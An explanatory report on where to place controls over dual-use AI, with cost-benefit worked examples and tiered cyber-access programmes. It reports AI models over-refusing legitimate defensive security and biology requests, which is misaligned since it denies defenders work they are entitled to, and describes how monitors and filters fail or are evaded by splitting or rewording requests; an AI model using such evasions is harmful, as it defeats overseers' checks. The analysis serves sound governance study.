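# Where to place controls on general-purpose AI capabilities: access, deployment, platforms or outputs

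## What are the four places where AI capabilities can be controlled?

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images or writing software, whereas older AI programs mostly did one job each. Developers train these models rather than programming each skill by hand. During training, the program processes a very large body of data, and its weights, a vast set of internal numbers, are adjusted until the outputs improve. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Few organisations can pay that, so a small number of developers supply a very large number of users.

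A capability is dual-use if it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Finding flaws in software is the usual example, because a company does it to repair its product and a thief does it to break in. Shevlane (2022) points out in *Structured Access* that AI is also dual-use in a second way, because someone can modify a model built only for beneficial purposes so that it serves harmful ones.

The wording of a request seldom shows its purpose. Someone who asks about the weak points of a country's plans against biological attack may be a teacher, an official or an attacker. Telling them apart requires knowing who is asking, what they are responsible for and what they do next. These facts lie outside the model, and different parties hold different pieces of them, so it matters where a control is placed.

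### Models, systems and agents

Most people only use AI models as part of a system, which is one or more models plus the software around them. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. The developer is the organisation that trains a model and decides how to release it, and the operator is the person or organisation that configures and runs the system. OpenAI is both developer and operator for ChatGPT. When a shop builds a customer-service assistant on another company's model, the shop is the operator.

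A chatbot returns an answer for a person to act on, while an agent is a model that uses tools in a loop and can act without a person approving each step. In the loop described by *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), the agent receives a task in ordinary language, the model chooses an action, a tool such as a web request or an email program carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. The order and number of steps aren't fixed in advance, so two runs of the same task can take different paths. One example in the paper is a financial agent that queries a database, fetches market data, runs a calculation and emails the result. Whether that email is routine or a leak depends on what the agent read earlier, so checking the email alone can miss the problem.

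In late 2026, such agents can do a great deal of coding work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates software tasks by how long they take a human expert. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about half the time at tasks of around five hours, and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, did so at tasks of about twelve hours. The second figure is imprecise (the 95% interval was 5.3 to 66 hours) because METR had few tasks that long. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, an earlier Anthropic model, on tasks with a checkable result. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. More than one company has models with strong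 coding skills. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 164 and Fable 5.1 at 167 on an index of software-engineering tests.

AI models are weaker at work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI tried models on its own office work, including graphic design and research planning, and *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave the two leading models an average score of 65%. In a later round with newer models, again none met the standard for an employee, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

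Acting online requires less than any of this. Agents already search the web, write software and make purchases, and an agent needs only a login and a tool that sends text to publish a post. Agents can therefore publish well before anyone would trust them to decide what to publish.

### Served access and downloaded weights

A developer can let people use a model in two basic ways. With served access, the model stays on the servers of the developer or a cloud company it chooses. Users send requests over the internet through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. With open weights, anyone can download the model's weights and run a copy.

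Shevlane compares served access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. People can use the model without getting the information needed to rebuild it. The developer can monitor how they use it, limit the number of requests, block users who break the rules, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. Under its early rules for GPT-3, OpenAI considered some uses generally safe, banned others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case.

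Releasing only part of a piece of software works badly as a control. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot called DialoGPT but held back the final piece of code, which produces the text, because they worried about offensive answers. Users could get no text without that code, but they could find a substitute online and use the full chatbot. Shevlane concludes that no amount of disclosure enables only good uses.

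Once the weights are public, the developer cannot see who runs the model or for what purpose, and cannot recall the copies. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual misusers but does not remove copies that others have saved or uploaded elsewhere. Users can also remove the safeguards, and they need not install a corrected version. Open weights also let a hospital keep patient data on its own machines and let researchers study the model directly. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* distinguishes hosted models, whose provider sets the conditions of use, from open-weight models, whose users set their own.

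There are steps in between. Some developers let customers further train a served model without giving them the weights. Some release weights under a licence that restricts use. A person who downloads weights may also run them on a rented cloud server, so a cloud company has the copy on its machines, but the developer still cannot see how it is used.

### A program that tests for a software flaw

Suppose a woman who maintains a small clinic's website reads that one of its components has a security flaw. She asks a coding assistant for a short program to test whether the clinic's server is affected. An intruder could run the same program against a stranger's server to find out whether there is a way in.

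She first needs access. If the assistant belongs to a company that buys served access from a developer, the developer must accept the company as a customer, and the company must accept her. The developer can read the requests it receives but may know only the company's account, not hers. The company knows her account and perhaps her payment details. Neither knows that she is responsible for the clinic's server, though either could ask for proof before allowing security work.

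Her request then goes to the model with the operator's instructions, which might limit the assistant to certain subjects. The model writes the program, and a filter may check it before she sees it. The filter checks only the code, which is identical for the clinic and for an intruder. A careful bad actor can also split a task across several conversations. Bengio and colleagues give the example of someone who asks in one conversation how to reach a car's ignition switch and in another which wires must touch to start it. A company that links the conversations may notice, but if the user asks a different company the second question, neither company has both halves.

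Once she copies the program to her own computer and runs it, the developer and the assistant's operator see nothing further. The clinic's server can record the probe, and the server's owner can fix the flaw, no matter who wrote the test. If she posts the program on GitHub to help others, GitHub has her account and the file, but not the conversation that produced the file.

If she had run a downloaded model, she would have been her own operator, and no developer would have read her requests. Controls could then have come only from the site where she downloaded the weights, GitHub if she published the result, and the owner of whichever server she tested.

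### A blog post that an agent publishes

A company that sells garden tools sets up an agent to write a weekly blog post. As the operator, the company writes the instructions and gives the agent a web search tool and a login to the company's blog, which runs on a commercial publishing service. Each Monday the agent searches for a topic, reads some pages, drafts a post and sends it to the service without any employee reading it first.

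The operator has the most power before the run. It can withhold the login and have an employee press "publish", restrict which sites the agent may visit, or log every step. The strictest option is a sandbox, a closed environment that stops an agent from acting on the outside world, but here that would also prevent the agent from doing its job, which is to post. The operator can see the agent's whole path only if it keeps logs and somebody reads them.

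If the developer serves the model, it receives a request at each turn of the loop, usually containing the instructions, the pages the agent has just read and the draft so far. But the developer does not see the finished blog and cannot tell whether an employee checked the draft. If an operator uses one company's model for research and another's for writing, each developer sees only part of the work.

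The publishing service can see the account, the text and the time of posting, but not the instructions given to an AI agent. A post from an agent can look just like one that an employee typed. The service can remove the post, limit its reach, label it or close the account.

Readers get only the finished text. It may carry a provenance mark, which is a signal in or attached to the content showing that AI made it, but people can remove or forge these marks. Readers sometimes know something that nobody earlier in the chain does. For example, if the post makes a false claim about a named gardener, the gardener is probably the first to recognise it as false, and can complain to the company or the publishing service.

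*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) also concludes that, in AI supply chains generally, no single actor has a complete picture of how the system works. The table shows what each party in the two examples typically sees.

| Party | Typically sees | Typically does not see | Can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, served access | Customer accounts; requests and answers over time | What users do with an answer; events on other services | Refuse or close accounts, limit use, filter, change the model |
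| Developer, open weights | Nothing about individual use | Users, requests and modifications | Publish a newer version, which users may ignore |
| Operator | Its instructions, tools, users and logs | How the developer trained the model; its users' activity elsewhere | Remove tools, require approval, cut network access, stop the run |
| Hosting platform | Uploaded models, files or posts; accounts; timing | The instructions; whether a person approved | Remove, label, limit reach, suspend accounts |
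| Recipient | The finished content, or its effects on a server | Who made it, and how | Check, ignore, complain, repair the flaw |

### The four places

Both stories pass through the same points, and at each of them a control has something different to work on.

- Access: a rule on who may use a model, or which version of it. It works on what someone knows about the user, and it acts before any request.
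- Deployment: the settings under which a model runs, including its instructions, tools, permissions, approvals, network access and logs. These are mostly the operator's choices.
- Hosting platforms: services that store or distribute models, or that carry what models and agents produce. They work on files, posts and accounts.
- Outputs: checks on generated content before delivery, and marks or rules that apply to it afterwards.

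The order roughly follows what Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse Chain, which runs from acquiring a capability to the harm and the response to it. Two kinds of measure fall outside the four. Developers can keep dangerous material out of the training data or train a model to refuse certain requests, which changes the capability before anyone has access to it. Potential victims can also protect themselves, as the clinic does when it repairs its server.

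Sources disagree about how much control to apply at each place. The essay *Responsibility follows control* bases its approach on road safety, where carmakers certify their cars, drivers pass a test, and bars can lose their licences, so each rule applies to whoever controls the relevant decision. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) accepts that responsibility is spread along the chain but argues that some risks are best handled in the model. For instance, preventing an agent from generating prohibited content is more reliable there than through overlapping safeguards added by each company that builds an agent. Critics of model-centred rules argue that constraining models holds back useful applications and does little to prevent harm, and *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* finds many of their arguments compelling.

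### Where the borders blur

Filters are hard to classify because they run inside a deployment, often because the operator switched them on, but act on content. From here on, filters count as output controls wherever they run and whoever runs them, including those that read the user's request as well as the model's answer. Deployment settings then cover what a model or agent can do, and output controls cover what content gets through.

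Cloud companies also fit in two places. One company may sell served access to a developer's model, rent out the machines on which customers run downloaded weights, and run a marketplace for other firms' agents. For this reason, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) treats cloud providers, agent platforms and model marketplaces as intermediaries in their own right. The simplest way to classify a cloud company is by the decision it is making. It is controlling access when it refuses a customer a particular model, while it is acting as a hosting platform when it removes an agent from its marketplace.

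The operator is often hard to identify. The European Union's AI Act separates the provider of a model, the provider of a system built on it and the deployer who uses that system, and "operator" here can mean either of the last two. For open models, Partnership on AI (2024), a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil-society groups, also lists those who adapt a model by further training before anyone builds a product on it. An agent may use several companies' systems through tools that its operator chose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the resulting chain has no provider in the Act's sense, although each system in it has one. The operator who connected the systems may be the only party who knows that the chain exists.

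## How can one judge whether a control is worth its cost?

A control in any of the four places prevents some harm and hinders some legitimate work. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) proposes a way to weigh one against the other. It defines misuse as the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes, which excludes accidents. Someone who uses an agent to post fake reviews is misusing it, but the garden-tool company whose agent posts a false claim by mistake isn't.

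The Misuse Chain has three stages. Someone acquires the capabilities needed to cause harm, the misuse causes that harm, and other people respond. In spear phishing, for example, an attacker writes to a chosen person while posing as someone that person trusts. The attacker needs a model that writes convincing messages, and also things that no model supplies, such as a working email account. The message then has to get past the mail service and fool the recipient. Afterwards, the police may look for the sender, and a bank may refund the money. Access rules, deployment settings and filters mostly act at the first stage. Hosting platforms mostly act at the second, by removing posts or limiting their reach.

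### Harm averted and value lost

Nearly every attempt to stop misuse also hinders good uses, which Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They express it as the product of two ratios:

- Misuse-Use Tradeoff = Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio
- Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)
- Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

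The Value Ratio describes the situation before anyone intervenes. A ratio of 1 means that misuse does as much harm as legitimate use does good. The average harm and average benefit both include effects on third parties. For instance, email would be less useful to everyone without spam filters, and Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that people would see 300 times as much spam.

The Targetedness Ratio describes the control. A control "catches" a request when it treats the request as misuse, rightly or wrongly, and a legitimate request that it catches is a false positive. The control's effect is the fraction of a caught request's harm or value that it removes. A refusal removes all the value of a legitimate request if the user has no other way to do the work, while a short identity check removes only a little.

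The paper defines the Targetedness Ratio in both an equation and prose, but only the equation works. Multiplied out, it gives the harm a control averts divided by the legitimate value it destroys, so a score above 1 means the control does more good than damage. The prose inverts this ratio, which would give a good control a low score.

### A filter and a ban

Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 1,000 are misuses, and each misuse does 200 times as much harm as a legitimate use does good. If one legitimate use does one unit of good, the misuses do 200,000 units of harm and the legitimate uses do 999,000 units of good. The Value Ratio is about 0.2.

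The service adds a filter that catches 90% of misuses and blocks 1% of legitimate uses. It averts 80% of the harm from the misuses it catches, because some of the people it blocks find another way to cause that harm. A blocked legitimate use loses all its value. The Targetedness Ratio is therefore (90 ÷ 1) × (0.8 ÷ 1), or 72, and the score is about 14.

This filter blocks 900 misuses and 9,990 legitimate uses, so only 8% of the requests it blocks are misuses. The reason is the low base rate, the share of all requests that are misuses. Legitimate requests outnumber misuses so heavily that 1% of them is more than 90% of the misuses. The filter still passes, because each misuse is so much more harmful than a legitimate use is valuable. On a service with ten misuses per million requests instead of 1,000, the same filter would score only 0.14. A low base rate also means that a monitor can do well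 in laboratory tests and still raise mostly false alarms in use. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports a monitor that detects 93.1% of harmful passages when set to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless sessions. If those rates held for ordinary requests with one misuse in a thousand, about 98% of its alarms would be false.

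Now suppose the service shuts down. This stops all misuse and all legitimate use of the service, but averts only half the harm because the other half moves to other services, so the shutdown scores 0.1.

If each misuse is 100 times worse, the ban's score rises to 10 and the ban passes easily. The filter is still better, as the table shows.

| | Filter | Total ban |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all misuse harm averted | 72% | 50% |
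| Legitimate value lost, in units | 9,990 | 999,000 |
| Score | 14 | 0.1 |
| Net benefit, in units | 134,010 | −899,000 |
| Score if each misuse is 100 times worse | 1,441 | 10 |
| Net benefit if each misuse is 100 times worse | 14,390,010 | 9,001,000 |

With these more harmful misuses, the filter still has a larger net benefit than the ban as long as it averts at least about 45% of all harm. Below that share, the ban's net benefit is larger, despite the enormous loss to legitimate users.

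Passing the test isn't enough to decide where to put a control, because several controls may pass at once and the one with the highest score need not be the best. For the original harm, a very cautious filter that catches only 10% of misuses but blocks one legitimate use in 10,000 would score 160, far above the first filter. Yet its net benefit would be about 15,900 units, compared with 134,010 for the first filter. The equation also omits the money a control costs to run and any loss of privacy, though Anderljung and Hazell mention both.

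### Where blocked users go

The result of the example depends heavily on substitution, which occurs when blocked users move to another model, provider or platform. The filter was assumed to avert 80% of the harm it catches, and the ban only 50%. If half the harm moved elsewhere in both cases, the filter would avert 45% of the total, and the two controls would come out almost level for the more harmful misuses. Legitimate users can also move, so a ban burdens them less than the table suggests.

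Research on crime gives some idea of how often people respond to a control by moving elsewhere. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made crime harder in particular settings. Crime usually didn't just move elsewhere, and when some of it did, the amount displaced was on average smaller than the amount prevented. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, the review found displacement in 26% of the instances where evaluators looked for it, and a spillover benefit, such as less crime nearby, in 27%.

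Moving to another website takes much less effort than moving to another neighbourhood, so online evidence is more relevant. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines services that charge a few dollars a month to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to the largest of these services. More than half of the seized sites came back, typically within a day, but with 80–90% less traffic. Attacks worldwide fell by 20–40%, but only for about six weeks at most, and a second round of seizures in May 2023 had little effect on attacks.

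Some customers clearly didn't follow the sites to their new addresses, so blocked users don't always find a way around a control. But the first month's figure can't be assumed to be permanent. A 30% cut that lasts six weeks comes to about 3.5% over a year, whereas a ban on a useful service harms its legitimate users every day it is in force. For AI, much depends on whether users can download a similar model.

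### Why act early at all?

Anderljung and Hazell think that later controls are usually better targeted. Someone who acts later can see what a user produced and where it went, whereas people writing a rule about who may use a model have to guess what users will do with it. Societies mostly handle deliberate harm this way, by punishing crimes after the fact. Exceptions include the built-in limits on where commercial drones can fly and the treaties that restrict the ingredients of chemical weapons.

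A later paper that shares an author, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), adds that early controls become less practical as a capability spreads. It divides the path to harm into five stages: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Controls on the first two stages work while few organisations can build the model, but training costs fall. Two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3 for an estimated $4.6 million or more, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Bernardi and colleagues therefore want more effort at the later stages. Against spear phishing, a company could make its staff's contact details harder to find, train them to spot false messages, and plant misleading documents on its servers in case a thief gets in.

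Waiting to apply a control helps in some cases but not all. A publishing service acts later than the developer, but it does not have the instructions used to generate a post. Some harms also happen too quickly for a later control to work.

Anderljung and Hazell name three conditions that favour acting early.

- Controls at other stages don't work well enough. Their example is nuclear weapons, which are so hard to defend against that states try to stop others from getting them.
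- The harm is large, either compared with the benefits or in absolute terms. An app made to undress people in photographs has so little legitimate value that losing it altogether is no loss.
- The control has little effect on legitimate uses.

The second and third conditions restate the two ratios. The first supplies what the equation lacks, a comparison with the alternatives.

Their toxin example shows how the conditions combine. In 2021 two researchers took MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program that normally penalises toxicity, and made it reward toxicity instead. Running on an ordinary laptop, it listed more than 40,000 toxins within hours, some predicted to be deadlier than known chemical weapons. Defending everyone against a new poison is very hard, so Anderljung and Hazell favour access through an API, with a filter on highly toxic results and an approval process for scientists who need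 them. They also rely on checks on orders at chemical suppliers, which they expect to matter more than the AI controls.

Some early controls are worth having mainly because they help later ones. A log of who generated what doesn't prevent misuse, but it lets investigators find the person responsible afterwards. An invisible mark in a generated image lets a social network label the image as AI-generated. Such measures burden ordinary users little, which counts in their favor. But a mark averts no harm if no platform checks for it, so it only makes sense to score the mark and the platform's check together.

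Anderljung and Hazell also argue that controls of this kind often work best when few people know the details, just as speed cameras catch fewer drivers who know where they are. In 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 had hidden safeguards against some AI research. After protests, including from AI safety experts, the company made them visible. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and that users might see more false positives while it refined the filters. Secrecy makes a filter harder to evade, but it also makes false positives more harmful, because a user who doesn't know about the filter can't rephrase the request, appeal or go elsewhere.

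### Missing numbers and rare disasters

The numbers in the worked example are invented. Anderljung and Hazell called for real estimates in 2023, but the figures that companies publish still don't provide them. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. That is about one in ten appeals, or 0.4% of bans. Neither figure is the false positive rate, because some people banned by mistake never appeal and the report doesn't give the number of legitimate accounts. It also doesn't give the number of misusers who escaped notice.

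One option is to use structured judgement in place of the missing measurements. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, rate a request on five points: how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how harmful that attack could be, how much expertise the answer contains, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users make such requests. They ignore the user's stated purpose because anyone can invent one. In one of their tests, three leading models refused a request, then carried out the same actions when the request had a different introduction.

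The five ratings roughly correspond to parts of the equation, but they apply to one request at a time. For instance, a model contributes little to an attack when asked to check private code for common flaws, much more when asked to write a program that exploits the flaws, and nearly everything when asked to find targets and run the program. Linder and colleagues describe the result as expert judgement, not measurement, and accept that it can miss an attacker who splits the work into many harmless-looking requests.

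Uncertainty is less of a problem when mistakes do less harm. *Navigating Dual-Use*, an article from the AI security company Irregular, starts from the view that every refusal policy will block some good requests and allow some bad ones. It lists five possible responses: allow, allow and monitor, allow after verification, refuse and monitor, and refuse. If the filter in the example sent people to an identity check instead of refusing them, and legitimate users lost a tenth of their request's value to the check, the score would rise from 14 to 144. That assumes the check stops as many misusers as the refusal did, which is a large assumption if they can buy someone else's account.

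Rare and extreme harms are harder to handle because the equation uses averages. Linder and colleagues note that a small fraction of cyberattacks does most of the damage. Suppose one of the 1,000 misuses accounts for half of all the harm. The average is still 200 units, but a filter that catches 90% of misuses can miss that one, and its score then drops from 14 to about 7. Such a miss wouldn't be just bad luck, because skilled attackers are also the most likely to get past a filter. If a disaster has never happened, its probability has to be guessed, and changing the guess from one in a thousand to one in a million changes that harm's contribution to the score a thousandfold. The calculation can still show which guess affects the score most.

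### Who pays for false positives

An average can also hide which users a control burdens most. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that the safeguards would trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the AI newsletter *The Batch*, collects findings from independent testers, who found much higher rates in some fields. The safeguards diverted about 8% of tasks in one general set of tests and about 35% in another made up of long tasks. The company Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

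Vals AI also scored the model in two ways, first with a weaker model answering the refused questions and then with every refusal counted as a failure. The overall score fell only from 75.1% to 74.9%, but the score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56%. The filter might have made the model close to useless for a biologist without a typical office worker ever noticing it.

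The people who lose most from a control may be those trying to prevent harm. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means closing off ways into a system. Students who said they had permission were refused more often than those who didn't (21.8% compared with 11.6%). The models date from 2024, so these percentages may not describe current models. The problem remains, though, because defenders still have to ask about attacks.

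This matters because the equation assumes that a blocked use is worth as much as any other. If the filter mostly blocks people who are repairing security flaws, each false positive loses more value than an average use provides. In the example, the filter stops being worthwhile once the uses it blocks are worth more than about 14 times the average. Attackers can also choose a tool without safeguards, which an employee of a hospital or bank often can't.

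### When several controls fail together

Since no control catches everything, developers and regulators often recommend using several at once. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together greatly reduce infection although none is completely effective. It recommends controls outside the model as well as inside it.

The benefit of layering controls depends on whether they fail independently. If they do, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their individual miss rates. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, all ten together still fail 10% of the time, and nine of them add nothing. *Data Governance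 for Generative and Agentic AI* criticizes the universal practice of recommending layers without stating what each one is worth.

There is good reason to doubt that filters fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separate programmers wrote software to the same specification. Their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in AI models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, so using two of the best filters together may add less protection than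 one would expect.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested checks that approve or stop an agent's actions, both alone and in combination, on a test set containing 560 actions that they should have blocked. Two AI judges, language models that read each proposed action, missed 10.5% each. Together they missed 5.2%, but would have missed only 1.1% if their errors had been independent. A list of fixed rules that searched the text for known patterns missed 13.4% by itself but only 1.3% when combined with one of the judges, almost exactly what independence predicts. Adding the rules to a judge therefore helped more than adding a second judge, even though the rules missed more actions on their own.

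In the worked example, the first filter misses 100 of the 1,000 misuses. An independent second filter of the same quality would catch 90 of them and avert 14,400 units of harm. It would also block another 1% of the remaining legitimate uses, doing about 9,900 units of damage, for a score of 1.5. But if it caught only half of what the first one missed, like Yang's second judge, it would avert only 8,000 units while still blocking as many legitimate uses, and so do more damage than good.

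Nobody tried to evade the checks in Yang's tests, but the rules still missed 52.9% of the actions they should have blocked in a set from subject areas they weren't written for. Someone who had read the rules could word a harmful action to get past all of them.

Controls in different places are more likely to fail independently because they rely on different information, but one weakness can still defeat two of them. For example, someone who steals an approved security researcher's account gets past the access check, and anyone who later reviews the account's activity may miss the misuse because they expect that researcher to ask about breaking into computers.

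## What does it achieve to control who may use a model?

A company that controls who may use its model can find out who is asking, whereas a filter that reads only the request can't tell a clinic from an intruder. Shevlane calls the general approach structured access, in which the developer gives people a controlled way to use a model instead of a copy of it. The main reason for it is that the developer can limit, record and end each person's use, which is impossible once people have copies.

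Shevlane divides the controls into two groups. Use controls determine who may use the model, for what purpose, and which of its abilities they may use. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from altering or rebuilding the model to get rid of the use controls. A use control can be part of the software or part of the procedure for getting access. For instance, a developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose illnesses could remove medical texts from the training data or turn away customers who want to offer diagnoses. The second option leaves the model's medical knowledge intact for everyone else. Laboratories that make DNA to order face a similar choice, and they screen the orders.

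Shevlane's main example in 2022 was GPT-3, which OpenAI opened to approved users. By late 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were running tiered access for computer security, giving people who pass more checks more of the same capability.

### From application to withdrawal

The help pages for the two programmes, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and the page on Daybreak from OpenAI, describe much the same procedure.

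1. An administrator applies for the whole organisation, or a person applies alone. Money doesn't secure a place, since OpenAI says that no contract or purchase guarantees access.
2. The company checks who the applicant is. Anthropic asks individuals for a passport or similar document and sometimes a live selfie, and asks organisations for a legal name, address and registration number.
3. The applicant describes their security work. For its higher tiers Anthropic also wants evidence that it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry. A LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.
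4. The applicant takes on security duties, such as a sign-in method that a fake login page can't defeat.
5. The company loosens its safeguards, so that its classifiers stop blocking certain kinds of request. In most organisations an administrator must first switch this on for particular people or projects.
6. The company monitors what users do. Anthropic normally keeps their data and has people review the activity that its automatic systems flag.
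7. The company can narrow or withdraw the access. Anthropic reserves the right to do this at its sole discretion when it sees activity that breaks its policies.

It takes much longer to fake a certificate or a client's reference than to invent a purpose. Checking such evidence beforehand also means users don't have to persuade the model, an approach that didn't help the students in Campbell and colleagues' study.

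### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

In May 2026 OpenAI offered three levels of access to GPT-5.5, then its leading model. The public got the model with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals, for work such as analysing malicious software or testing whether a fix works. A smaller group, beginning with defenders of critical infrastructure, got a version called GPT-5.5-Cyber for penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before real attackers do.

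OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows the difference between access levels with two requests about a published flaw in a common tool for building websites. The first was for a program that exploits the flaw, with instructions. At the standard level, the user got either a warning that the chat had been flagged or a refusal with harmless alternatives, such as a program that checks which version is installed. At the second level, the model wrote the attack program and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on. This is roughly what the woman who maintains the clinic's website was asking for.

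The second request was to run the attack against a live server at a named web address. The second-level model declined and offered to help check systems the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber built the tools to attack the address and tested them on the practice server.

Nothing in that request shows that the user was allowed to test the server. OpenAI had vetted the user, and the user had promised to attack only systems they had permission to test, but nobody had checked this target. OpenAI acknowledges that wider access will require more confidence about which systems people are targeting and whether the work is authorised. It says its safeguards still block malicious activity at the top level of access, such as stealing passwords or breaking into third parties' systems, but the model can't determine whether a system belongs to a third party.

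OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and didn't expect it to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5. A vetted user was therefore getting a more willing model, not a better one. That changed in August, when the company renamed its tiers Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red and released GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it had also trained to find unknown flaws and combine them into attacks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version completed a set of advanced requests, such as getting around a login or building a chain of exploits:

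| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue access removes the outer filters, but the model itself still declines nearly all of these requests, so a Blue user who needs help with advanced work gains almost nothing. The test doesn't cover the routine defensive work that Blue is meant for, so Blue may be far more useful than one would infer from the 2% figure. The test shows that OpenAI can make a model much more permissive for chosen customers, but because it counts answers without regard to who was asking, it doesn't show whether OpenAI chose the right customers.

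OpenAI has since tightened the rules for individuals. In August it said approved individuals could have either tier. By the end of November individuals could apply only for Blue, although OpenAI mentions a few exceptions. The newest general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, keeps its standard safeguards for Blue users, so an independent researcher who has passed the identity check faces the same restrictions as someone who hasn't. The most advanced security model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a separate approval on top of Red, which in effect makes it another tier.

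### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave roughly 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had not released to the public, so that they could look for flaws in important software. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, and that Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

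The restriction was meant to be temporary. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, and wanted defenders to fix as much as they could before then. It also said hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools, but a programme with 200 members could reach only a small fraction of them.

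By October the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). On 2 November Anthropic's public dashboard listed 37,966 possible flaws found by its models. Outside reviewers had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Repairs are much harder to count, but a separate public ledger listed 217 of its 7,349 entries as fixed.

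The security company VulnCheck criticizes these figures in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), noting that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. VulnCheck counted 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the public catalogue of known software flaws (CVEs), about 0.5% of the year's total, and knew of attackers using only two of those flaws. It also reports that the project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a related Anthropic scanning service, a much worse record than the dashboard's 94%.

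The German site KIberblick compared the criticism with Anthropic's own figures and found it only partly justified. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project, so if Microsoft or Cisco quietly repairs a flaw it found in its own product, the repair doesn't appear in the ledger. The percentage fixed also depends on the denominator. The 217 fixes are 3% of the ledger entries but only 0.6% of the possible flaws, most of which no outsider had reviewed yet.

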